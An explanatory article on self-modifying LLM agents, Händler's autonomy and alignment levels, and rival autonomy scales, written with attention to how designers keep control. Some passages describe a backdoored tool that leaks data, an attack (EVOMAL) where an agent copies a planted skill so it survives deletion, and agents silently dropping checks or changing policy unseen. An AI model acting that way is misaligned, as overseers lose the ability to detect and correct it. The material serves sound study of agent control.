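# Levels of Autonomy in LLM Agents and Designer Control of Agents That Modify Themselves

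## What an LLM agent is and which of its parts it can change

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and works through several steps towards a goal. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that answer customers' emails or operate a web browser. Many agents follow fixed rules that their developers wrote beforehand. Others change themselves as they work by storing lessons from earlier jobs, writing tools and keeping them, rearranging their own procedures, or generating data used to retrain the underlying model. The research literature usually calls such agents "self-evolving" or "self-improving", but "self-modifying" is more neutral, since a change can also be for the worse. A self-modifying agent is one that makes lasting changes to parts of itself that shape its later behaviour.

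An agent that modifies itself can pass its designers' tests and then change substantially within days. The designers still control it if they can limit what it becomes, predict how it will change, detect bad changes and correct them. Whether they can do this may well depend on which parts the agent can change and on who decides which changes stay.

### A model inside a scaffold

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again, and many repetitions produce a paragraph, a piece of code or a request to another program. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives high probability to text that people wrote, and further training on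 good answers and rewards makes it useful as an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a "stateless inference engine", meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a model seems to remember last week's conversation, other software has put a record of that conversation back into its input.

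That other software is the scaffold, which comprises everything in an agent except the model's weights: instructions, memory, tools and the code that connects them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where "harness" is another word for scaffold. For example, when a customer asks an online shop's service agent where a parcel is, the scaffold sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and the model then writes a reply to the customer. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing can run for two steps or two thousand without human intervention.

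The designer is the person or organisation that builds the agent and sets its rules. Thorsten Händler, whose scale of autonomy runs from static through adaptive to self-organising, calls the designer the "system architect". The user is the person who gives the agent a goal. A programmer who writes an agent for her own use is both, but the shop's customer has no say over how the service agent works. In the formal scheme of *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the user is part of the agent's environment, along with the computer system on which the agent acts. The environment supplies the feedback that drives self-modification, so a user with no authority over the design can still influence what the agent becomes.

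### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides the changeable parts of an agent into four categories, which are the model, memory, tools and workflow. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) names the same four as the main directions of current work. The prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Gao and colleagues group it with memory under the heading "context", because both are text that the scaffold feeds to the model, while Ren and colleagues give it a category of its own.

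The effect of a piece of information on an agent depends as much on which part holds it as on what it says. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) follow the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" through an agent. On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. In long-term memory it becomes a personal preference, in a stored skill it becomes a decision rule, and in a workflow policy it can influence many later tasks, including purchases.

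**Model weights.** In a method called Absolute Zero, one model alternates between setting coding tasks and solving them, and a training procedure updates its weights from the results. Such changes are slow and costly, and they affect the model's behaviour everywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the training. They are also the hardest to inspect, because an engineer can confirm that millions of numbers have changed without learning what the model will now do differently. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights undoes the change completely, but it also loses everything useful the model has learned since. Removing only one bad habit is much harder, and Chen and colleagues point out that a record of which update was applied does not establish which behaviours a repair has removed.

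**Memory.** Mem0, a memory system for agents, extracts facts from recent conversations, then adds them to a store, merges them with older entries or deletes entries they contradict. A memory lasts until something overwrites or removes it, but it affects behaviour only when the scaffold retrieves it. Most memories are plain text that anyone with access can read, though MemGen builds its memories in the model's internal numerical form. Deleting an entry is quick but may not remove its influence, because the agent may already have written a summary that preserves its implication or a skill that reproduces the behaviour without consulting the entry.

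**Tools.** Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves successful routines as small programs and calls them again in later tasks. Other agents fetch code from public repositories. A saved tool persists as a file that a programmer can read, but this helps only if someone reads it. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that adopts a useful-looking public program with a hidden backdoor that leaks data. Deleting the tool stops further use of that copy, but the agent may have made others. In EVOMAL, an attack that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent writes a new skill that imitates a planted one and stores it in the library under another name, so the new skill remains after the planted one is deleted. Deleting a tool also doesn't recall messages it has already sent.

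An agent's **workflow** is the order of steps, the division of labour among several models, and the rules for retries and approvals. AFlow represents workflows as code and searches through alternative versions, running them and using the results to guide the search. A search like this could remove the checking step from an agent that drafts, checks and then sends, if faster versions score higher. Workflow changes persist, as changes to any program file do. They are readable, and an earlier version is easy to restore, but they affect every later task. A small edit can also have large effects, such as turning a retry rule into an endless loop or causing anything labelled routine to be approved automatically.

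Ren and colleagues judge that changes to the scaffold are typically faster, easier to inspect and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Scaffold changes are surely easier to inspect, but they are easier to reverse only while designers know what else each change has affected. Designers can restore old weights completely from a backup, but in a scaffold with a year of interlinked notes, skills and procedures, there may be no single entry they can remove to restore the earlier behaviour.

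### One round of self-modification

Shao and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, express self-modification as an update rule:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ = (M, mem, T, W) stands for all the changeable components together, namely the model, memory, tools and workflow. Many papers, including the survey by Ren and colleagues, use θ for the weights alone. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions during a task. The feedback r indicates how well the task went, and can come from outside, as a test result or a rating, or from the agent's own critique. The function f takes θ, τ and r and returns the revised components θ'.

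This example follows the shop's service agent through one round, expanding a case that Shao and colleagues sketch. At the start, θ consists of a model, an empty memory, two tools (order lookup and refund) and a simple workflow of reading, looking up and replying. A customer complains that a parcel is a week late. The agent looks up the order, finds the delay, issues a refund and writes an apology. This sequence is τ, and the customer's five-star rating is r. In this design, f then prompts the model to summarise what worked and stores the result, perhaps "customers with delivery questions respond well to refunds". Only the memory has changed, so θ' = (M, mem', T, W). The next customer only wants to know the delivery date, but the scaffold retrieves the note and places it in the model's input, and the agent offers a refund that the customer didn't ask for.

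The problem comes from the objective used to choose f, not from an attacker or a broken rule. According to Shao and colleagues, designers usually choose f to maximize the sum of u(τ, r) over all tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance. If u counts stars but leaves out the cost of refunds, the note counts as an improvement.

Chen and colleagues take f apart to show where a designer could intervene. One mechanism proposes candidate changes, another selects among them (possibly choosing none), and a third commits the selected change. They attach two separate quantities to each candidate δ: û(δ), a score for how useful it seems, and c(δ), the evidence that the change is safe and authorised. A high û does not supply c. They then model what happens when usefulness alone drives selection. Let p(δ) be the probability of each candidate before selection, and let β measure how strongly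 selection favours high scores, so that the selected change follows the distribution

q(δ) ∝ p(δ) · exp(β · û(δ))

Differentiating the expected risk of the selected change with respect to β gives

d E[risk] / dβ = Cov(risk, û)

with the covariance taken under q. Harder selection therefore raises expected risk exactly when the riskier candidates also tend to score higher. Take two notes that are equally likely at first, one recommending refunds (score 1, risk 1) and one recommending quick replies (score 0, risk 0). With β = 0 the refund note wins half the time; with β = 1 it wins 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3, 95 per cent. Had the quick-reply note scored higher, the same pressure would have made the agent safer. Chen and colleagues offer the identity as a diagnostic and do not claim that real agents show a positive covariance, which is a matter for experiment.

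### Adapting, keeping a change, and changing the procedure

The update rule helps to separate three things that the word "self-improvement" often runs together.

An agent can adapt within a single task without modifying itself. In Self-Refine, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The trajectory τ grows longer and the answer may improve, but θ stays the same, so the next task starts from the same agent. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count a revision as a change to the agent only if it alters something the agent will reuse, so saving a revised document is not enough. Other work applies this distinction less strictly. Gao and colleagues require a self-evolving agent to show a "persistent, policy-changing effect", yet they discuss Self-Refine among their examples because they decided against a rigid threshold that would exclude early forms.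 Temporary adaptation can still do harm, since text that lasts for one call can trigger a payment, but it is not self-modification because the agent is unchanged afterwards.

An agent makes a lasting change when it goes from θ to θ', as the service agent does when it saves its refund note. The function f stays as the designer made it, and the designer can at least read the rule for adding notes to the store.

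In the third case the agent changes f itself. Liu and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and use "recursive self-improvement" only for systems in which the improver itself improves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 speculation about machines that design better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's later definition, which requires a system to get better at improving and not just at its tasks. The service agent would fall under this case if it could rewrite the rule for which experiences become notes, for instance by deciding to use only five-star conversations. Ren and colleagues describe how an ordinary agent might reach this point by storing a skill for editing its own prompts or tools, then later using that skill, or another, to improve the stored skill.

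It is less clear how far anyone has got in building systems that can change their own mechanism of change. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places such systems in the last of its three stages and writes of exploring "the possibility". Liu and colleagues warn that a system can produce better agents each round while its update procedure stays fixed, so rising scores do not prove that the improvement is recursive. The difference matters considerably for control. The outer loop is the part of a self-modifying system that selects, tests and keeps changes, and as long as the agent cannot alter it, designers have one stable component at which to refuse a change.

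### How common each kind is

Two surveys allow a rough count by part. Chen and colleagues assigned each of 683 papers to one part. Gao and colleagues marked which parts each of 24 representative methods changes, so a method can have several marks.

| Part | Papers in Chen and colleagues | Methods in Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 45 | 2 |
| Memory | 202 | 8 |
| Instructions (prompts) | no separate category | 13 |
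| Tools and skills | 110 | 16 |
| Workflow or architecture | 326 | 12 |

The two columns put different parts first, and neither ranking deserves much trust. Chen and colleagues rate 549 of their 683 placements as low-confidence and say that the totals describe their collection, not the field. Their workflow category is also broad. It includes ReAct, a 2022 method that interleaves reasoning with tool calls and need not make any lasting change. The table by Gao and colleagues is a set of examples. It lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, as a method that changes prompts and architecture.

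Weights come last in both columns, by a wide margin. Part of that gap comes from how the work was classified. AgentGen generates practice environments and tasks for training an agent. Gao and colleagues do not mark it as changing weights, but Shao and colleagues test it as a case of weight change. Chen and colleagues count work on model updates as central only where an agent's own loop creates, selects or loads the update, which leaves out most research on training. Ren and colleagues, who apply no such filter, treat weight changes as one of two main pathways and cover a large literature on them. The gap probably also has a practical cause, since a company that builds an agent on another firm's model can usually rewrite the whole scaffold but often has no access to the weights.

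## The three levels: static, adaptive and self-organising

A company that can rewrite an agent's whole scaffold still has to decide how much of it to fix in advance and how much to leave to the agent. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, classifies systems by that decision. The taxonomy covers multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles divide a task among themselves. Händler thinks its principles apply to other AI systems, and the three levels also make sense for a single agent.

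Händler distinguishes autonomy from automation. Automation means a system completes tasks without human input, while autonomy means it makes decisions about those tasks without human intervention. A program that emails invoices every night is fully automated but has almost no autonomy.

### Independence from the designer's rules

At level 0, static autonomy, agents carry out tasks under rules they cannot change while running. The rules may include options and alternatives, so a static system can behave differently from one run to the next. At level 1, adaptive autonomy, agents can adjust how the system works to suit each case, but only within a framework the designer has set, such as a protocol with adjustable steps or a set of prompt templates. At level 2, self-organising autonomy, agents devise their own way of working and revise it as they learn from experience.

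The three levels differ in how far a system's agents can change the way it works while it is running. In a static system, the agents can't change how it works, however many branches its rules contain. In an adaptive system, they can change it, but only within the framework the designer provided. In a self-organising system, they can also go beyond that framework.

Neither test mentions the user. Händler writes that autonomy at level 2 means being "independent of architect-defined rules and mechanisms", not being free of user intervention. An agent that asks its user before every step is still self-organising if it worked out the steps itself, whereas a static agent might run unsupervised for a year. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines autonomy by how far an agent operates without its user.

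Händler isn't entirely consistent on this point. An earlier passage in the same paper describes autonomous agents as working "without human supervision". The shorter conference version, *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures*, keeps that phrase but omits the sentence about user intervention, so someone who knows only that version could easily think the levels measure how closely people watch the agent.

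### A refund agent at three levels

Suppose a customer writes to the online shop's service agent to say that her €60 lamp arrived with a scratched base. She wants to keep it and get a partial refund.

In the static version, the designer has written two refund rules. The agent refunds the delivery charge if a parcel is more than seven days late, and refunds an item's price if the customer returns it. Everything else goes to a member of staff. The model reads the message, works out which rule applies and writes a reply in its own words. Neither rule covers a scratched lamp that the customer wants to keep, so the agent passes the case on, however many times the same problem comes up.

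In the adaptive version, the designer supplies a set of remedies (partial refund, voucher, replacement or return), a €50 limit per refund and some prepared steps, such as asking for a photograph or checking the customer's earlier orders. The agent chooses which remedies and steps to use, and in what order. For the lamp, it asks for a photograph, skips the order history and refunds €15. It cannot raise the limit or add a remedy of its own, such as posting a repair kit.

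In the self-organising version, the designer gives the agent access to the shop's systems and the goal of settling complaints fairly at a reasonable cost, but no refund procedure. The agent sets up a second agent to judge damage from photographs, writes a tool that looks up second-hand prices, and refunds €15, the amount the scratch took off the lamp's resale value. A month later it stops asking for photographs, because customers who had to send them gave lower ratings. Nobody at the shop wrote this policy or knows about it unless they check.

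The adaptive and self-organising agents both sent the customer €15. An agent's level depends on where its procedure came from, so a designer who checks only the refunds and replies could miss the difference.

### How far users can adjust the system

Händler's alignment scale measures how far users can influence or adjust the system. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "alignment", which Händler acknowledges, that an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions and values. The scale combines who sets the conditions (the designer or the user) with when they set them. At level 0, integrated alignment, the designer builds the constraints into the system and users cannot alter them. At level 1, user-guided alignment, users set preferences or limits before the system starts. At level 2, real-time responsive alignment, users can adjust the system while it runs, and it prompts them for decisions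 at important points.

Händler justifies this order with the "cone of uncertainty", the idea from software engineering that uncertainty about a project shrinks as work proceeds. Designers know least about any particular task. Users know more, but they may phrase a goal badly or leave something out and not notice until the agent is already at work.

Händler says that the scale does not reflect the quality or effectiveness of the alignment techniques, so a system at a high level can still have bad goals or safeguards that fail. If a dishonest customer can raise the refund limit in the middle of a conversation, the agent is real-time responsive, even though the shop loses money. An agent with sensible limits that no customer can change gets the lowest level.

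Händler treats autonomy and alignment as separate scales, not as opposite ends of one, which together give nine combinations. The names below are Händler's, and the example is the refund agent.

| | Static autonomy | Adaptive autonomy | Self-organising autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated alignment** | Rule-driven automation: fixed steps, and no settings for the customer | Pre-configured adaptation: the agent chooses among the shop's remedies, and the customer has no settings | Bounded autonomy: the agent devises a procedure within limits that only the designer can set |
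| **User-guided alignment** | User-guided automation: the customer ticks "replacement" on a form, and fixed steps follow | User-guided adaptation: the agent chooses among the remedies that the customer has ticked | User-guided autonomy: the agent devises a procedure around preferences stated at the start |
| **Real-time responsive alignment** | User-supervised automation: the customer can correct the fixed steps as they run | User-collaborative adaptation: the customer can change the agent's choice of remedy as it works | User-responsive autonomy: the agent devises a procedure and revises it as the customer responds |

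Händler calls a combination "balanced" when both levels are the same, since agents and users then gain responsibility together. The term does not rank the combinations. For routine tasks with predictable conditions, Händler considers static rules more reliable and recommends them, along with integrated alignment if the system needs no information from the user.

Bounded autonomy complicates the definition of level 2. Under bounded autonomy, agents organise themselves but keep to limits that the designer has specified, so self-organising agents cannot be independent of all the designer's rules. The definition makes more sense if it means that agents choose their own procedures. The designer of a self-organising refund agent no longer decides how it settles a complaint, but can still have the payment system refuse any refund over €50. This remaining power is very important to what it means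 for designers to control an agent.

### Four viewpoints and twelve aspects

A system can be static in one respect and self-organising in another, so Händler rates its parts separately. The parts come from four viewpoints adapted from Kruchten's standard model of software architecture.

- **Goal-driven task management** has three aspects: decomposition (breaking a goal into tasks), orchestration (handing the tasks out) and synthesis (combining the results).
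- **Multi-agent collaboration** also has three: the communication protocol, prompt engineering (how agents write the prompts they use) and action management (how they carry out, delegate and evaluate work).
- **Agent composition** has four: generating agents, defining their roles, using memory and managing the network of relations between agents.
- **Context interaction** has two: integrating resources, meaning which tools, data and outside models the system can reach, and utilising them.

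That makes 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 12 aspects. Each has three possible levels of autonomy and three of alignment, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations per aspect and 12 × 9 = 108 single-aspect options in total. A whole system needs one combination for every aspect, which gives 9¹², or roughly 282 billion, possible profiles.

The direction of influence between the viewpoints changes with the level. In a static system, the agents, procedures and tools that the designer has installed determine what the agents can do for a user, and Händler calls these dependencies "availability-driven". In a self-organising system they run the other way and are "requirements-driven", because the goal determines how the agents collaborate, which agents the system needs and which tools they look for. The static refund agent can offer only what its two rules and its refund tool allow, whereas the self-organising one started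 from the complaint and created an agent and a tool to deal with it.

### Seven systems from 2023

Händler applied the scheme to seven open-source systems, reading their documentation, code and any research papers, and trying them out. Zapier, a commercial tool for automating office workflows, served as a contrast. In the table, 0 is static, 1 adaptive and 2 self-organising.

| Aspect | Auto-GPT | BabyAGI | SuperAGI | HuggingGPT | MetaGPT | CAMEL | AgentGPT | Zapier |
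|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Orchestration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthesis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Communication protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt engineering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action management | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent generation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
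| Role definition | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory usage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network management | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource integration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource utilisation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All seven systems were self-organising in breaking down goals, and six were in managing actions and in using tools. Six were static in their communication protocol, use of memory, network and integration of resources. Of the 84 ratings, 34 were static, 23 adaptive and 27 self-organising. The designs typically let the model decide how to do the task but gave it very little control over the rest of the system.

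Händler groups Auto-GPT, BabyAGI, SuperAGI and AgentGPT as general-purpose systems. Auto-GPT, a typical example, turned a user's goals into a list of tasks. One agent carried out the tasks in order of priority, while two others created and ranked them. BabyAGI worked in nearly the same way. SuperAGI and AgentGPT let the agent's role vary more with the goal.

HuggingGPT, which Händler treats as a type of its own, accounts for eight of the 27 self-organising ratings. A single central model chose specialised AI models from the Hugging Face platform and combined their outputs. Its static ratings for communication and network mean little, because it had no other LLM agents to communicate with.

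In MetaGPT and CAMEL, agents with defined roles worked together. MetaGPT imitated a software company, with agents handling requirements, design, coding and testing in a fixed sequence. In CAMEL, one agent gave instructions and another carried them out, in a strict dialogue.

Users had little influence on this. Händler rates alignment as integrated in 72 of the 84 cases and user-guided in the other 12, of which six are in SuperAGI, three in CAMEL and three in AgentGPT. Zapier has seven user-guided aspects by itself, but its users had to spell out the steps before it could do anything, so they were not refining something the system could already do alone.

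No system was real-time responsive in any aspect, but this finding depends on a strict reading of the word "adjust". Some systems showed their reasoning and let the user approve or halt the next action. Auto-GPT asked for permission before each step unless the user switched it to "continuous mode". Händler does not count this veto because the user could not change the plan, though the definition of real-time responsive alignment includes asking users for decisions at critical points. If a shop's agent is about to refund the wrong customer, being able to stop it might matter more than being able to edit its plan.

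These ratings describe products as they were in 2023, and some of the findings are out of date. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares six current agent scaffolds. One, Cline, asks for human approval at every sensitive action, and another, Codex CLI, offers graded permission modes. Under Händler's definitions, choosing a permission mode before the agent starts would count as user-guided alignment.

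### How well the scheme holds up

Händler rated the systems alone and reports no check by a second rater. Händler describes CAMEL as self-organising in prompt engineering and action management in the text, but rates both as adaptive in the table. Changing the table to match the text would give CAMEL three self-organising aspects instead of one. Händler also mentions that BabyAGI's users could configure a few constraints on the language model, but gives BabyAGI no user-guided ratings. These problems don't overturn the broad pattern, which rests on aspects where six or seven systems share a rating, but they make comparisons between individual systems much less reliable.

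A second rater would have trouble telling level 1 from level 2. Adaptive agents work within "flexible infrastructures and protocols" that the designer supplies. Self-organising agents may also work within "highly generic infrastructures" if they can modify them. The rater must judge when a framework is generic enough to no longer count as the designer's. HuggingGPT gets the top level for integrating resources because it could pick from a very large pool of models, although its designers had chosen the pool and connected it. Auto-GPT gets the bottom level because its designers had chosen a small set of tools. The two ratings seem to reflect how many resources each system could use as much as any difference in kind.

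Agents that write code make the boundary even harder to draw. An agent whose only tool is a command line can use it to write and run nearly any program, including new tools, so in practice it is free to extend itself even though its tool list is fixed. A rater who looks only at the list might classify its integration as static, and would miss most of what the agent can do.

Mixed levels cause further difficulties because the aspects affect one another. In one of Händler's examples, agents are self-organising in how they split up tasks and collaborate, but static in their access to outside resources. They plan to use a data source, find that they cannot reach it and leave the task incomplete. The refund agent would get stuck similarly if it promised a customer €80 and the payment system then refused anything over €50. Händler saw such dead ends in the 2023 systems, along with endless loops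 in which an agent kept refining a solution or two agents never finished their conversation. Händler suggests that mixed levels are one cause of these problems.

Yet a static part can also limit a self-organising one. In most of the seven systems, the agents could use tools as they liked, but only from a list the designer had fixed. They could manage their own actions, but only within a fixed communication protocol. A high rating for tool use therefore doesn't show that tool use was unrestricted. One also has to look at the ratings of the aspects it depends on, which an average would hide.

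*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) suggests that mixing levels can improve results. Its experiment covered 25,000 tasks, eight models, eight ways of coordinating and groups of four to 256 agents. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents took turns but let them choose their own roles, which in Händler's terms is roughly a static protocol with self-organising roles. It outperformed central coordination by 14 per cent and full autonomy by 44 per cent. Models below a certain capability did better with a rigid structure. Mixing levels therefore does not always lead to Händler's dead ends, and much may depend on which aspect the designer fixes. The comparison concerns performance, not control. Letting agents choose their roles may make control harder, since eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, far more than a designer could easily have reviewed in advance.

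The taxonomy's most serious limit for the study of self-modifying agents is that its levels measure only self-organisation. Händler notes that autonomy can also include "self-enhancement", which the taxonomy's definition does not cover. The description of level 2 mentions learning from experience, but the criteria for the 12 aspects do not require a change to last beyond the current task. The criteria also leave out the model's weights, because the taxonomy deals with the layer in which agents interact, which is roughly the scaffold.

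As a result, a system at a higher level does not necessarily have more capacity to modify itself. Auto-GPT's self-organising decomposition produced a new plan for each goal, but the plan disappeared with the task and left the agent unchanged. The service agent stored its notes under a fixed rule that it could not alter, so its use of memory was static. It still modified itself when it saved a note recommending refunds, so a designer would be wrong to read "static" as meaning that the agent stays the same.

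The levels fit self-modifying agents better when applied to the outer loop. A static outer loop would keep a new refund note only if it passed, say, 100 test conversations under rules the agent could not change. In an adaptive one, the agent could set the number of conversations anywhere between 50 and 200. In a self-organising one, the agent could rewrite or drop the test. Händler does not extend the taxonomy in this way, and one cannot tell from the 2023 ratings how those seven systems would have scored.

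### Later uses of the levels

*A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM-based systems into adaptive and self-organising ones, with no static level. The wording is close to Händler's, though the passage does not name him. Adaptive agents adjust within a framework set by the system's architects, for instance by changing a search strategy when the results are poor. Self-organising agents adapt "without predefined structures", and may assign tasks to one another or form coalitions. This is stricter than Händler's level 2, which allows a generic framework as long as the agents can modify it. Taken literally, the definition would exclude almost any real system, since a designer has at least written the code that the agents use to exchange messages. Jin and colleagues also cite one work under both headings, which suggests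 that they find the boundary hard to draw.

The static level provides a baseline for judging what extra freedom achieves. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) makes roughly this comparison. In its tests, a model with more available actions, fewer validation checks and no confirmation delays completed 17 of 25 tasks and made two unsafe changes. Under tighter constraints, 23 of 25 tasks succeeded. The six-task difference is small, but it is evidence against the assumption that more freedom makes an agent more useful.

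Händler uses "bounded autonomy" for self-organising agents with integrated alignment, while *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* uses it for constraints on individual actions. Formal contracts specify what the model may request, and software outside the model carries out the requests. An agent could work under such contracts while following a static procedure. The company MongoDB uses the term for agents that earn more authority in stages. A product described as having bounded autonomy may therefore be at any of Händler's three levels.

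*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls Händler's taxonomy the closest to its own. It treats the alignment scale as a finer-grained version of what it calls user control, which is a more accurate name for what Händler measures. It also relates the autonomy scale to the number of agent calls per task. Calls are easy to count, but their number is a poor substitute for the levels. A static agent makes many calls when it checks 10,000 orders against one fixed rule, while a self-organising agent might redesign the refund procedure in three calls.

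*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts measures of autonomy into three groups, based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user and the user's role towards the agent. Händler's test fits none of these groups because it concerns the designer.

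## Other scales of autonomy and how agents are placed on them

Most scales of autonomy rank a system by how it divides work with the person using it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known version today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' driving levels, which run from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car can steer and accelerate by itself, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, it does all the driving under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5, it needs none anywhere.

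Händler's levels measure independence from the designer, an idea with a separate history. In Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer" instead of its own observations and learning. Organic computing, a field that developed in Germany in the 2000s, studied systems with many self-adjusting parts. Its researchers aimed for "controlled self-organisation", in which the parts arrange themselves while a separate observer and controller monitor the whole system and intervene if it leaves the permitted range. This is close to what Händler calls bounded autonomy.

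### What the scales measure

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general. Its scale measures how much a system can do without its principal, the person or system that directs it.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. To show that this role doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, they imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and is asked each time to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 (L1), the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. At L2, they edit a plan together and split up the steps, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At L3, the agent leads, and the user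 can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. At L4, the agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or approval for the report's format. At L5, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the same relationship by the AI's role. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible but does not determine which level people should use.

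| Level | What the system does alone, in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Role of the user, in Feng and colleagues | Role of the AI, in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | (no such level) | No AI |
| 1 | One task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Operator | Tool |
| 2 | A range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Consultant | Collaborator |
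| 4 | All tasks, but only in certain circumstances | Approver | Expert |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Observer | Agent |

The same word or number can mean different things in different columns. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 in Morris and colleagues, but to the person at level 3 in Feng and colleagues. Even specialists have trouble matching the scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, equates level 3 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with L2 in Feng and colleagues. But an agent at that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel level does most tasks alone and needs input only on critical decisions, which seems at least as close to L3 or L4.

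Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, use functional thresholds instead, so a system moves up a level when it gains a particular ability. They designed the scale for social scientists who use language models in research, and illustrate it with email handling.

| Level | Type of system | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LLM-as-Tool | None | Summarises a message on request |
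| 1 | LLM-as-Role | Memory | Replies in the style of an executive assistant |
| 2 | Agent-like LLM | Pursuing a goal through a task | Learns the user's preferences and drafts replies |
| 3 | Fully agentic LLM | Access to an environment, planning and coordination | Monitors the inbox and follows up without prompting |
| 4 | Multi-agent system | Coordination among agents | Several agents divide an organisation's email between them |
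| 5 | Complex adaptive system | Emergence and adaptation | Many agents simulate how an organisation's working norms develop |

The top two levels require several agents, so a single agent cannot rank above level 3, however independent it is. Level 1 is also inconsistent, because it requires memory but includes an email assistant that has none beyond its current prompt. Still, this scale is more relevant to self-modification than the previous three because level 5 requires agents to adapt, and their opinions and behaviour change as they interact.

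Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model controls the program around it. In a "simple processor", the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In a "router", the model picks one of several paths. In a "tool call" system, the model chooses a function and its inputs, and in a "multi-step agent" it also decides whether to continue. A "fully autonomous agent" creates and runs new code. This scale is the closest of the five to Händler's, since developers write less of the code at each higher level.

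### High on one scale, low on another

The static refund agent applies its two fixed rules, and nobody approves its refunds. Compare it with a coding agent that plans its own way through a job and writes new programs, but works from a plan that a programmer has edited and needs the programmer's permission for every command. The published definitions put them in roughly these places:

| Scale | Static refund agent | Supervised coding agent |
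|---|---|---|
| Independence from the designer (Händler) | Static, the lowest of three | Self-organising in its planning, the highest of three |
| Role of the user | Observer, the highest of five | Collaborator, second of five |
| Model's control of the program | Router, second of five | Fully autonomous, the highest of five |
| Tasks done alone | Level 1 or level 4 | Level 2 |

The refund agent has two possible ratings in the last row because the definitions don't specify which tasks to count. It does only a small part of customer service, which suggests level 1. But it does everything in the circumstances its rules cover, and people handle the rest, which fits level 4.

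Scales can also differ on whether asking for help makes an agent more or less autonomous. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run shell commands and manage files, but they rank only at level 2 on Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, and these agents couldn't do so reliably. By contrast, an agent ranks lower on Feng and colleagues' scale if it is designed to consult its user more often.

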